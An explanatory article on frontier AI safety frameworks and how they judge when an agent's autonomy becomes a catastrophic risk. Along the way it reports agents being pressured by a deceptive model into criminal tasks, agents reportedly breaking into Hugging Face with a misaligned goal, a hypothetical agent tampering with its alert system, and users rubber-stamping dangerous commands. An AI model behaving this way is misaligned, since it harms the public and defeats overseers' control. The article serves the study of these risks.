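# When an AI agent's autonomy becomes a catastrophic concern: severe-harm thresholds in risk assessment

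## AI agents and the safety frameworks that assess them

An AI agent is an AI model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, calling software tools and reacting to the results. The companies that build the most capable models publish policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find one. Much of what the companies try to foresee in these policies concerns agents. At some point a system may be able to do enough without human direction to cause mass death, enormous economic damage or a loss of human control over AI, and the companies want to recognise that point before they reach it. Lawmakers and independent evaluators have since taken up the same problem.

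### From language model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. If a user tells it that a web shop's orders are failing, it will list likely causes, which a person then has to check. A developer turns the model into an agent by wrapping it in an ordinary program, called a scaffold, that supplies the goal, a list of tools (such as a file reader, a command line and a web browser) and a format for requesting them.

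Given the failing shop, the model writes a short plan and then a request to open the error log. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the log's contents to the text the model reads. The log shows that a security certificate has expired, so the model first requests a renewal and then a test order. The test order fails for a different reason, which the model could not have planned for because nobody knew of it yet. The model investigates that too, and the loop repeats until an order succeeds and the model writes its report. A model can only take in so much text at once, so on longer jobs the scaffold also keeps a memory, often just a file of notes that the model writes and later rereads.

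This loop can run without a person. The shop's owner can choose to approve every step, only the risky ones, or none, so an agent's autonomy depends on how people set it up as well as on the model's ability. The agent's tools matter just as much. An agent that can only read the log can at worst misreport it, but giving it the password to the payment system would let it stop the shop from trading.

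OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) distinguished single actions from chains of actions at the bottom of its autonomy scale. A model that could take single actions when told to was rated "low", on the reasoning that the step is usually clear and its outcome easy to understand. A model that could reliably chain varied actions together and acquire resources, for instance by renting a cloud server or completing a paid freelance task, was rated "medium". When a model chains actions together, the person who set the goal may see only the final result.

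### How a framework gets from a feared harm to a decision

The frameworks differ a good deal in detail, but they share a line of reasoning that starts with a threat model, a description of how things could go badly wrong. For example, someone might direct an agent at the systems that run a power grid and leave it to find its own way in. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the current version, sets five tests that a danger must pass before the company tracks it closely. There must be a plausible causal path to severe harm, a way to measure the ability involved, and harm that is large enough. OpenAI puts a figure on how large, which not every developer does. The outcome must also be new, meaning that nobody could have achieved it with the tools of 2021, and it must either happen at once or be impossible to remedy. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not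 fit these tests.

The developer works backwards from the scenario to the ability it depends on. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains this step most clearly. The company analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then looks for the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow one. For the power grid, that might be finding unknown flaws in well-defended systems and exploiting them without help. A capability threshold is a written description of that level of ability, at which a system could contribute to severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. OpenAI says its thresholds cover what a system might help someone do "or might be able to do on its own", so they also cover autonomous action.

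A capability threshold limits what a model can do, without estimating how likely a disaster is. This is practical because a developer can test an ability before release, whereas the chance of disaster also depends on who obtains the model and how well their targets defend themselves. However, knowing that a model has crossed a threshold is not enough to determine how much danger there is.

The next step is testing, where the main worry is underestimating what a model can do. A model may fail because the testers gave it poor tools or too little computing time, or because it refused a task it could have done. Getting a model to show the most it can do is called elicitation. OpenAI tries to do this by testing a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best scaffolds available, but still treats the result as a lower bound. Automated tests come first, each with a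 score set in advance as a warning sign, and human experts follow if the results are unclear. Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below the real one, because a model could otherwise pass the real one between assessments.

Assessment still requires judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to satisfy Californian and European rules, acknowledges that some tests can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. OpenAI has therefore sometimes treated a threshold as crossed only because it could not show otherwise.

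If the model exceeds the threshold, the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. OpenAI distinguishes two ways the harm could occur. A malicious user could direct the model to cause it, which the company can guard against by training the model to refuse, monitoring for abuse and restricting access. Or the model could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer or user did not intend, and could cause the harm without anyone asking. Refusing bad requests helps little in that case, so the company needs evidence that the model behaves well unprompted, oversight that catches it when it does not, and limits on what it can access. Both cases also call for protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who steals them can remove the safeguards.

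The decision to release a model depends on its residual risk, the danger that remains once safeguards are in place. For its main thresholds, Google requires a "safety case", a written argument that can be assessed and that shows the risk has been reduced to an acceptable level. Google's framework does not quantify "acceptable". It refers to proportionality and to balancing safety with innovation, and Google concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Google also considers which models are already on the market, because a new model adds little risk if a rival's public model is as capable and has weaker safeguards. OpenAI reserves a similar right to relax its safeguards if it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This approach is reasonable, but it means that the least careful developer can lower the safety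 standard for the others.

When safeguards must be ready matters for agents because a company's own staff usually use a new agent before any customer does. Google requires deployment safeguards against misuse only before a model goes outside the company. For dangers from automated research and misalignment, it also requires them before "high-risk" internal uses, such as letting the model build security infrastructure.

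Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) gave as the reason, in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, that models at that level might act without direction and that Google would probably be using them to develop and deploy further AI. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at its lower severity threshold, and during development as well at its higher one.

OpenAI had to apply that higher threshold in the summer of 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, said the company could not rule out the higher level of cyber ability in Astra, a forthcoming model. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment. It cited Astra and a security incident involving Hugging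 Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, reported OpenAI's conclusion that the model had crossed the threshold.

So the threshold did affect OpenAI's actions. But the 2025 framework commits OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI let some Astra training continue under its strictest new controls. OpenAI kept that commitment only if those controls count as the adequate safeguards that the framework had left unspecified. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in mid-August it was still planning the update.

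A company can pause development or release even when no threshold requires it. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic had said in April that it may pause development even where its policy does not require it.

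The last step is to publish the assessment. A system card covers one model and reports the tests and their results, usually with the reasons for releasing the model. A risk report covers a developer's models together and assesses their overall risk, with supporting arguments. Companies redact both, so outsiders can check the reasoning only against the evidence that is published.

### Where the thresholds came from

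METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025, and nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds.

AI companies' safety frameworks have covered autonomy from the start. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in September 2023, and in a later history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) mentions an autonomy evaluation built around tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In December 2023, OpenAI made "model autonomy" one of four dangers it tracked, alongside cyberattack, persuasion, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Google DeepMind (2024), Google's AI laboratory, also made autonomy a separate domain in its first framework in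 May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more have joined since.

Safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice and are now partly required by law. According to METR, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe in it how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Without that last condition, a developer could define only tiers that its model had already reached.

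### Three vocabularies

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into Tracked Categories, which have thresholds, and Research Categories, which it studies but does not yet consider ready for thresholds. The Tracked Categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, for abilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a Critical threshold, for abilities that create new routes to severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which makes the decision.

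Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, which are meant to cover harm that is significant but not severe. OpenAI also uses these words, but with different meanings: "critical" is the higher of its two thresholds, and "tracked" describes a category of danger.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to pair each Capability Threshold with Required Safeguards, graded by AI Safety Level (such as "ASL-3"). Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it now pairs its thresholds with the company's own planned mitigations and its recommendations for the whole industry. The rewrite also introduced Risk Reports, which quantify risk across the company's deployed models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which list its safety goals. The latest version that Anthropic (2026) lists is 3.4, in effect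 since July 8, 2026.

### What an autonomous agent would have to do

OpenAI and Google no longer have a separate threshold for autonomy. In 2025 OpenAI split its old autonomy category into three. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category. Long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions that realizes a serious threat, without human direction) and autonomous replication and adaptation (an agent copying itself and keeping itself running) became Research Categories, because OpenAI considered their threat models too immature. Google now treats agency as one of several general abilities that bear on every danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still uses autonomy as a heading, but the first danger under it is misalignment in high-stakes settings.

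Autonomy is not harmful by itself. An agent that reconciles invoices for a week without supervision is highly autonomous but poses little danger. Even in 2023, OpenAI justified its autonomy category by what autonomy makes possible, such as misuse that adapts to attempts to shut it down. Autonomy still matters to the assessment. OpenAI would accept, as an argument that a misaligned model is safe, that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. It would also accept that the model lacks the access it would need to do harm, but that access depends on what people have allowed the model to do and may change within hours.

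Each framework therefore has to specify what an autonomous agent must be able or allowed to do before it counts as a catastrophic concern. Developers have considered four areas: cyberattacks that need no human help, agents that copy and sustain themselves, the automation of AI research, and the access that people give to a system whose aims they may have misjudged.

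## What autonomy means for an AI agent

People use the word "autonomy" both for what an AI agent is able to do on its own and for what it is allowed to do on its own, though an agent can have either without the other. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the European Union's code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), includes both senses among the possible sources of large-scale risk. It lists "capabilities to operate autonomously" among a model's abilities. It puts "degree of model autonomy" in a separate list about how people set up and release a model, as an example of the level of human oversight.

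The word "agent" has no settled definition either. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and tool use. The definitions differ on whether an agent must choose its own steps or only has to get a result without help.

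### Four senses of the word

This section gives each meaning of autonomy its own name. Ability is whether the agent can finish a piece of work unaided. Permission is whether it may take a step without a person's approval. Self-direction is whether the agent chooses its goals without human direction, as well as how to pursue them. Access is what the agent can reach (accounts, tools, machinery) and what it is authorized to do there.

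An agent can have ability, permission to act unsupervised, initiative or access to important systems without having the other three. A strong coding model that fixes an assigned bug in a sealed test environment, with a person checking each command, has ability but little of the rest. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that has permission but can use only a calculator, running all day in the background of an application without supervision. A chatbot told to do whatever seems worthwhile may show initiative by proposing its own projects, even if it can't carry out any of them and needs approval to start. An agent might also have access to a payment system through its master password, but need approval each time it uses the password and follow fixed instructions, most of which it carries out incorrectly.

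### Levels defined by the user's role

Feng and colleagues' own scheme is about permission. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", and name each level after the role left to the user. To show how the levels differ, they trace one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, through all five levels with the same model and tools.

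| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests searches and summarises on request. |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work in parallel. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, asking the user for expertise and preferences. The user can request changes. |
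| L4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action. |
| L5 | Observer | The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch. |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a choice the developer makes, separate from the agent's capability and its environment. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which grows with the agent's tools. Their scale has no level for self-direction, since even at L5 the work begins with a request from a person or another AI agent.

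Users, as well as developers, choose an agent's level of autonomy, and they can raise or lower it within the same product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, when its default was to ask before each action. New users approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some of them had probably switched from approving each action in advance to watching the agent and interrupting when needed.

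### Agency as a set of features

Much of this vocabulary goes back to Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They declined to draw a line between agents and other software and described four features that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can accomplish a goal from its operators or designers without a concrete specification of how.
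- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to make predictions over a long horizon.

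To produce a literature review with a search engine, for example, the user types the queries, picks the papers and writes the text. A more agentic system can do all of this when given only the topic.

Chan and colleagues say that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact, but they do not treat autonomy as the whole of agency. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but stay inside the factory and affect only the product, so they are autonomous without having agency. Directness of impact does not distinguish permission from access. A system can affect the world directly because nobody has to approve its actions or because somebody has connected it to a machine, and the two cases need different remedies. Underspecification means that a person sets the goal but leaves the system to work out how to reach it.

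Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate an agent separately on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each from 0 to 5, and call the four ratings together its agentic profile. The autonomy scale adapts the scale engineers use for self-driving cars. It runs from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal (the person or system in charge of it) dictates, to A.5, where it performs every task without oversight.

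Efficacy is the agent's power to change its environment. It depends on how much control the agent has (constrained, intermediate or comprehensive) and on whether the environment is simulated, "mediated" (the agent reaches the real world only through people) or physical. Constrained control of a simulation rates E.1, and each step up on either scale adds one, up to E.5 for comprehensive control of a physical environment. An agent that can only observe rates E.0 in any environment. Goal complexity rises from a single goal that the agent pursues directly, through goals it must break into parts, to GC.5, where it can generate goals of its own. Generality rises from one task to the whole range of human cognitive work.

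On these scales, a Waymo driverless car rates A.4 and E.4 but G.2, because it only drives. ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot from 2022, rates A.2 and E.2 but G.3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that new tools or a new deployment can change a system's profile even when the underlying model stays the same. Their efficacy scale is the best treatment of access among these schemes. The autonomy scale is less clear, because its levels describe both what a system can do independently and how closely someone oversees it. Self-direction appears only at the top level of goal complexity, so the scale has no place for an agent that sets itself simple goals.

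### From an autonomy level to a risk tier

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) assigns a single risk tier to agents that organisations build for themselves. The assessor picks one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels, then scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. These include action authority (from read-only to executing full transactions), system reach (from one internal system to third-party ones), reversibility, and autonomy again, measured as the amount of human supervision. A 3 on any dimension, or level L5 by itself, puts the agent in the high-risk tier. A 2 on any dimension makes it at least medium risk. ARC also averages the scores, but the average never changes the tier, because it cannot reach the cut-off of 1.5 unless at least one dimension scores 2 or higher, and that score already determines the tier.

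Liu and colleagues defend this severity by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property. The argument is persuasive for access but, as Anthropic's February figures suggest, much less so for permission. The company had its model Claude rate nearly a million agent actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Routine checks on whether computer systems were running averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals such as metallic sodium around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. These are a model's estimates, and Anthropic could not tell which actions were simulated, but the pattern is what one would expect. Under ARC, a status checker that runs at L5 goes into the high-risk tier, where the recommended controls include outside validation and reporting to regulators.

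Access is also easy to misjudge. ARC's own worked example gives a purchasing and payments agent a score of 1 for action authority, which the rubric reserves for systems that only read or advise. If the agent had been scored as one that executes transactions, it could have received a 3 and been placed in the high-risk tier instead of the medium one.

Other schemes from 2026 also keep autonomy and access separate. *Recursive Governance* (2026) scores autonomy on a five-point scale based only on how much humans review, and scores potential harm separately. Singapore's government published guidance on agents in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). For companies that want to comply, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists access to sensitive data, the scope and reversibility of actions, the level of autonomy and the complexity of the task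 as separate things to assess. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) instead combines permission, ability and access in its autonomy scale, where the top level is a system that can acquire resources, create further agents or modify its own deployment.

| Scheme | Ability | Permission | Self-direction | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Kept separate | The five levels | Missing | Kept separate, as part of agency |
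| Chan and colleagues | Underspecification, long-term planning | Directness of impact | Missing | Partly, in directness of impact |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Goal complexity, generality | Autonomy | Only at GC.5 | Efficacy |
| Liu and colleagues | Missing | Autonomy level and score | Missing | Action authority, system reach |

### Four hard cases

A few lines of ordinary code that start a waterworks pump at two every morning have access and standing permission, but almost no ability and no goals. Feng and colleagues' scheme does not apply to this script, because it covers only agents that contain at least one AI model, though the operator's role matches that of an L5 observer. For Chan and colleagues, the script would resemble the factory robot, which is high on directness of impact and near zero on the rest. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile fits the script better, because it would combine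 the lowest ratings for autonomy and goals with an efficacy of E.3 or more. ARC would put the script in the high-risk tier, which would be right if a mistimed start could flood a street, but it would also put a script that emails a reminder every morning in that tier, because that script runs unsupervised too. A capability test of the pump script would miss the danger, which comes entirely from the pump it controls.

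A chatbot that writes a workable attack plan but has no tools is the reverse case, with considerable ability and no access. Classified by the user's role, it sits at L1, which correctly describes its permissions but doesn't show how dangerous it is. Chan and colleagues' features are a better guide to the danger because they cover working out the means to a stated end and planning far ahead, and the chatbot can do both. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would place it in a mediated environment, where a system with enough influence over people can reach E.4, the same level as a Waymo car. ARC has no dimension for what the chatbot knows. Its nearest one, "blast radius", depends on how widely the system reaches, so a public chatbot would get the same score whether it wrote recipes or attack plans. The plan is dangerous only if somebody carries it out, so developers treat this case as misuse and can set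 thresholds for it without mentioning autonomy.

The third case is a coding agent whose user approves every step without reading it. Formally, the agent cannot act without approval, but in practice nobody checks its actions. Feng and colleagues would still rate its autonomy as low based on its design, ARC would give it 1 out of 3 for autonomy, and Chan and colleagues would find a human in the loop. Feng and colleagues list this problem, "meaningless rubber stamping", among the open questions for L4 agents.

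Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so that figure is weak evidence of whether users check them. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. They may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing these requests with an automated check. Still, the result makes it hard to treat an approval button as proof of oversight. Users do read some of what an agent shows them, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of single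 requests.

When a thousand narrow agents work together, it is hard to decide what to assess. One finds addresses, another drafts messages, a third checks replies, and none could do much harm alone. Under ARC, the group gets the tier of its riskiest member. This works if one agent directs the others, because commanding a fleet of agents scores a 3. But if the agents only pass work along, every member may be low-risk, and ARC then rates the group low-risk too, whatever it can do together. Liu and colleagues leave fuller treatment of such systems to future work. User roles have a different problem, because an agent that waits for another agent's instructions is at L1, with that other agent as its operator, even if no human is anywhere in the chain. The features and profiles of the two agency schemes can describe the whole group, provided the assessor thinks to treat it as one system.

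### What a test can measure

A capability test measures an agent's ability, because the testers decide what the agent is permitted to do and what it can access. Those decisions can make the results misleading. Feng and colleagues imagine one agent that passes a test of whether it can earn money on its own, and another that fails because it stops to ask for approval. If users would approve its requests, the two agents carry similar risks.

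Their remedy is an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts the tasks alone, then a standby user helps a little more in each round until the agent reaches a set success rate. The least help that suffices determines its autonomy level. This is more informative than a pass or a fail, but it mostly measures how much help the agent needs, which is again a matter of ability. An incompetent agent would need a lot of help and so receive a low autonomy level, even if a company left it running unsupervised.

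Tests can only partly measure self-direction. Testers can give a model a vague goal, or none, and record what it pursues, which shows its tendencies under those conditions. But whether the model gets proper direction after testing depends on the people who deploy it.

An agent's permission and access depend entirely on how it is deployed. Access is easier to check, since someone can list the agent's tools and accounts, but the list soon goes out of date. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would certify an agent's maximum level of autonomy. These certificates would therefore need renewal whenever the agent's tools or environment changed.

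How much autonomy people allow an agent can only be learned by observing its use, and it can be much less than the agent is able to handle. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours about half the time. In early 2026, only about one in a thousand of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work lasted longer than 42 minutes. Anthropic notes that the two figures measure different things, since METR's is the time a human would need, but still concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. Anthropic has this usage data because it runs Claude Code. When other companies build agents on its models, it often cannot see whether a person reviews what the agent does.

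## Why autonomy, tools and long tasks are taken to raise risk

The case for treating an agent's autonomy as a source of severe risk has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Most routes to severe harm take many steps of skilled work.
2. The people who do that work are a bottleneck, because few have the skills, and a check, because some would refuse or report it.
3. Agents with tools can increasingly do the steps themselves.
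4. Human review thins out as agents work faster and for longer.
5. Anyone with enough computing power can run many copies of an agent, which multiplies a single fault or a single bad actor.
6. More autonomy therefore means more severe harm, unless safeguards grow with it.

Every premise has exceptions, and they affect which agents deserve the most concern.

### Misuse, accident and misalignment

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over a hundred experts helped to prepare, separates malicious use of AI from malfunctions and, among malfunctions, distinguishes ordinary unreliability from loss of control. Autonomy plays a different part in each.

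In a case of misuse, an extortionist uses the agent to break into that network, which would otherwise have taken several skilled accomplices. In an accident, the hospital's own agent is told to free up disk space and deletes patient records. Nobody intended harm, but the agent works alone, so no technician checks the list of files before they are deleted. In a case of misalignment, the hospital's agent has come to treat a low number of security alerts as its goal, so it interferes with the system that raises them. It can do this because it has access to that system and works unsupervised for long enough.

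Greater skill reduces some risks and increases others. A more reliable agent deletes fewer records by mistake, but it is more useful to an extortionist and does more damage if its aims are wrong. People also tend to supervise a reliable agent less, so its rarer mistakes may spread further before anyone notices.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: the system has the necessary capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and people deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to do so. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities. In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body that Bengio co-chairs, published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel reported that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment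 were all present when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer.

Part of the difference comes from how the two define "loss of control". The February report used the term only for situations where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The panel used it whenever people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, and did not predict a severe case.

### Skilled work and its physical limits

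A mass-casualty attack or a long blackout normally takes planning, specialist knowledge and many actions in the right order. Some of those actions are physical, which is the best reason to doubt that an agent could perform the whole sequence. Producing a dangerous pathogen takes a laboratory, materials, practical skill and repeated trials, none of which software can supply directly. Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to assess how much such material barriers still limit people, and they listed useful robotic work among the things AI could not yet do.

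An agent could get around some of these limits by coaching a person through the laboratory work, paying a contractor or operating automated equipment. But a contractor may ask what the order is for, so hiring one brings back some of the human checks that autonomy was supposed to remove. The premise is therefore strongest for harm done entirely by computer. In biology, the more immediate worry is a model that advises a person.

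Court records give a rough idea of how much crime a computer could help with. In *ANCHOR*, Song and Qi (2026) collected 5,770 opinions from US criminal cases. They classified the crimes in 2,296 of them, about 40%, as ones where the defendant had time to use a computer and a computer would have been instrumental. Ordinary crimes are a poor sample of catastrophes, but the figure suggests that an agent would be little help in many crimes.

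An agent can cause some severe harms in very few steps. If it already controls a dam's gates, it could flood a valley with one wrong command. Long sequences of skilled work matter much less when an agent's owner has already given it control of something dangerous than when it must first gain that control itself.

### People as a bottleneck and a check

If a plot needs twenty specialists and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that nobody does is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If agents do most of the work and the plot needs only two people, that chance rises to about 90%. The 5% is invented, but the example shows how even a small chance that each person will report a plot can protect society when the plot needs many people.

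People can also fail badly as a check. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) cites research on bystanders who do not help in emergencies and on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, where well-meaning people in an organisation let a known danger pass. In such cases the twenty specialists aren't independent, because each is reassured by the others' silence. The bottleneck remains, though, because plotters still have to find people with the skills, whether or not those people have scruples.

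A more hopeful objection is that the model can refuse to help, as a reluctant specialist would. Developers train models to refuse criminal requests, and if the training works, every copy refuses. Song and Qi tested this on command-line agents, which operate a computer through typed commands. They turned crimes from the court opinions into tasks and tried eight models. In the simplest condition, they removed the openly criminal wording and gave the agent one of 300 tasks directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused all of them, GPT-5.2 refused 62% and Gemini 3 Flash refused 5%.

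On 30 of the tasks, Song and Qi then had each agent deal with a second model, which they had trained to deceive. It played a determined criminal and changed its approach whenever the agent refused. All eight agents eventually complied on every task. Claude Haiku 4.5 took the longest to comply, about 20 turns on average, compared with four or five for the open models. A human specialist who refuses a criminal's request may remember it and call the police, but a criminal refused by an agent can often start again with one that has no memory of the first attempt.

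ANCHOR is less informative about how much harm would follow. A single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each run from 0 to 100 on how much the agent had helped with the crime and, separately, on the scale of harm its output could enable. With the persistent criminal, the average of the two scores was between 65.3 and 82.8 for every model. Song and Qi interpret scale scores above 70 as a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses, and around four in five runs of the three commercial models scored that high.

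There are two reasons not to treat these results as estimates of damage. Whenever an agent used an outside application, another model simulated the application's response, so no real bank could block a payment and no real victim could grow suspicious. Song and Qi also told the judge to assume that the agent's output would be successfully deployed and continuously maintained, even though this is often the hardest part of a crime.

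The harm scale is unclear because the judge's instructions equate a score of 100 with hundreds of millions of dollars or thousands of deaths, while the paper equates scores of 40 to 55 with losses of hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. Human reviewers checked that 30 of the rewritten tasks were still criminal but did not check the harm scores.

The scores are more useful for comparing conditions, since the same judge applied the same scale throughout. When Song and Qi gave Claude Haiku 4.5 realistic workplace files and simulated internal company applications, its score for scale rose from 65.7 to 83.7. Its score for going beyond the request rose from 29.6 to 55.2, although its score for helping with the crime fell from 98.6 to 88.2. This is some evidence that tools and context affect what an agent produces. Song and Qi did not test a less autonomous version of the same models, so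 their results don't answer their opening question of whether greater autonomy invites greater risk.

### Whether agents can finish long tasks

The usual reason for doubting that an agent could carry out a complicated attack is that small errors add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent and any mistake ruins the job, its chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*. With 99% reliability per step, the agent has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps and practically no chance of completing 1,000. With 99.9% reliability, its chance of completing 1,000 steps is about 37%, so making errors ten times rarer allows a task ten times as long with the same chance of success.

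The assumption that any mistake ruins the job is weak, because agents can correct their own errors. The agent that repaired the web shop made a test order, saw it fail and investigated. If an agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors, only (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) of its steps leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of success becomes (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))ⁿ. The table gives this chance for an agent that makes an error on 1% of its steps.

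| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

The agent makes errors at the same rate in every row. Once it can repair its mistakes, its reliability on single steps no longer determines how long a task it can finish. Repairs require extra steps, but these usually take an agent little time or compute.

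Errors still behave as in the original calculation when an agent cannot undo them or when nothing in the environment reveals them. An agent cannot undo setting off an alarm during a break-in, for example, or sending money to the wrong account. A program that crashes produces an error message, but a false belief about how a target's staff behave may produce no warning until the plan fails. An attack that depends on secrecy probably involves more of both kinds of error than ordinary programming does, so success at long software tasks may overstate what an agent could do against a defended target.

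Bengio and colleagues also reported that agents lost track of their progress, often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles and struggled to recover from basic errors in longer work. But their evidence dates from before December 2025, and they described rapid improvement. Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier, and the length of task they could manage was doubling about every seven months.

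A July 2026 report by the United Nations panel put the doubling time for task complexity at four to seven months, according to Business Standard. That means growth of about 3.3 times in a year at the slower rate and eight times at the faster one. Doubts based on failures from a year ago are therefore much weaker now.

### Review at the speed of an agent

An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions an hour. A reviewer who needs thirty seconds per action can check only a third of them, even working nonstop. The reviewer must either slow the agent down, which makes it much less useful, or let most actions through unread. Many users want agents because they can work unsupervised. UN News (2026) describes agents that complete complex assignments "with little or no human oversight".

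Even when people check an agent's work, they may not pay close attention, as Anthropic found when it planted dangerous commands. Bengio and colleagues describe a wider tendency, called automation bias, to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny.

Reviewing fewer of an agent's actions does not necessarily reduce oversight proportionally. A person can also supervise an agent by approving its plan, limiting its access, inspecting the result or, as Anthropic's experienced users seem to do, interrupting when needed.

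Supervision of this kind works well when mistakes are reversible. If the hospital's agent deletes records that have a backup, a technician can restore them the next morning. Inspecting the result does not help if the first visible result is the harm. Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that because agents act directly on the world, a failure can cause damage before anyone can intervene. Irreversible actions therefore most need a person's approval beforehand, and they may be a small share of the total.

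A developer could also have other AI systems review an agent's work, since they can keep up with it. Whether that is enough depends partly on the reviewer recognising the agent's mistakes, which is doubtful if both run on the same model.

### What happens when agents are copied

Running another copy of an agent takes only computing power, and the copy behaves much like the first, whereas human specialists take years to train and differ from one another. A criminal using agents is therefore no longer limited by the supply of labour. In one of ANCHOR's case studies, Song and Qi had the agent plan a fraud that would run a thousand chatbots at once. The agent produced designs for managing thousands of conversations, more than any person could hold, but nobody tested whether the system would have deceived anyone.

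Copies also allow repeated attempts. An agent with a 37% chance of completing an attack has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Copies of one model share weaknesses, so their attempts would not be fully independent and the true chance would be lower. An attacker might still accept a failure rate that a hospital would not accept in an administrator, provided that failures use few resources and do not alert the target.

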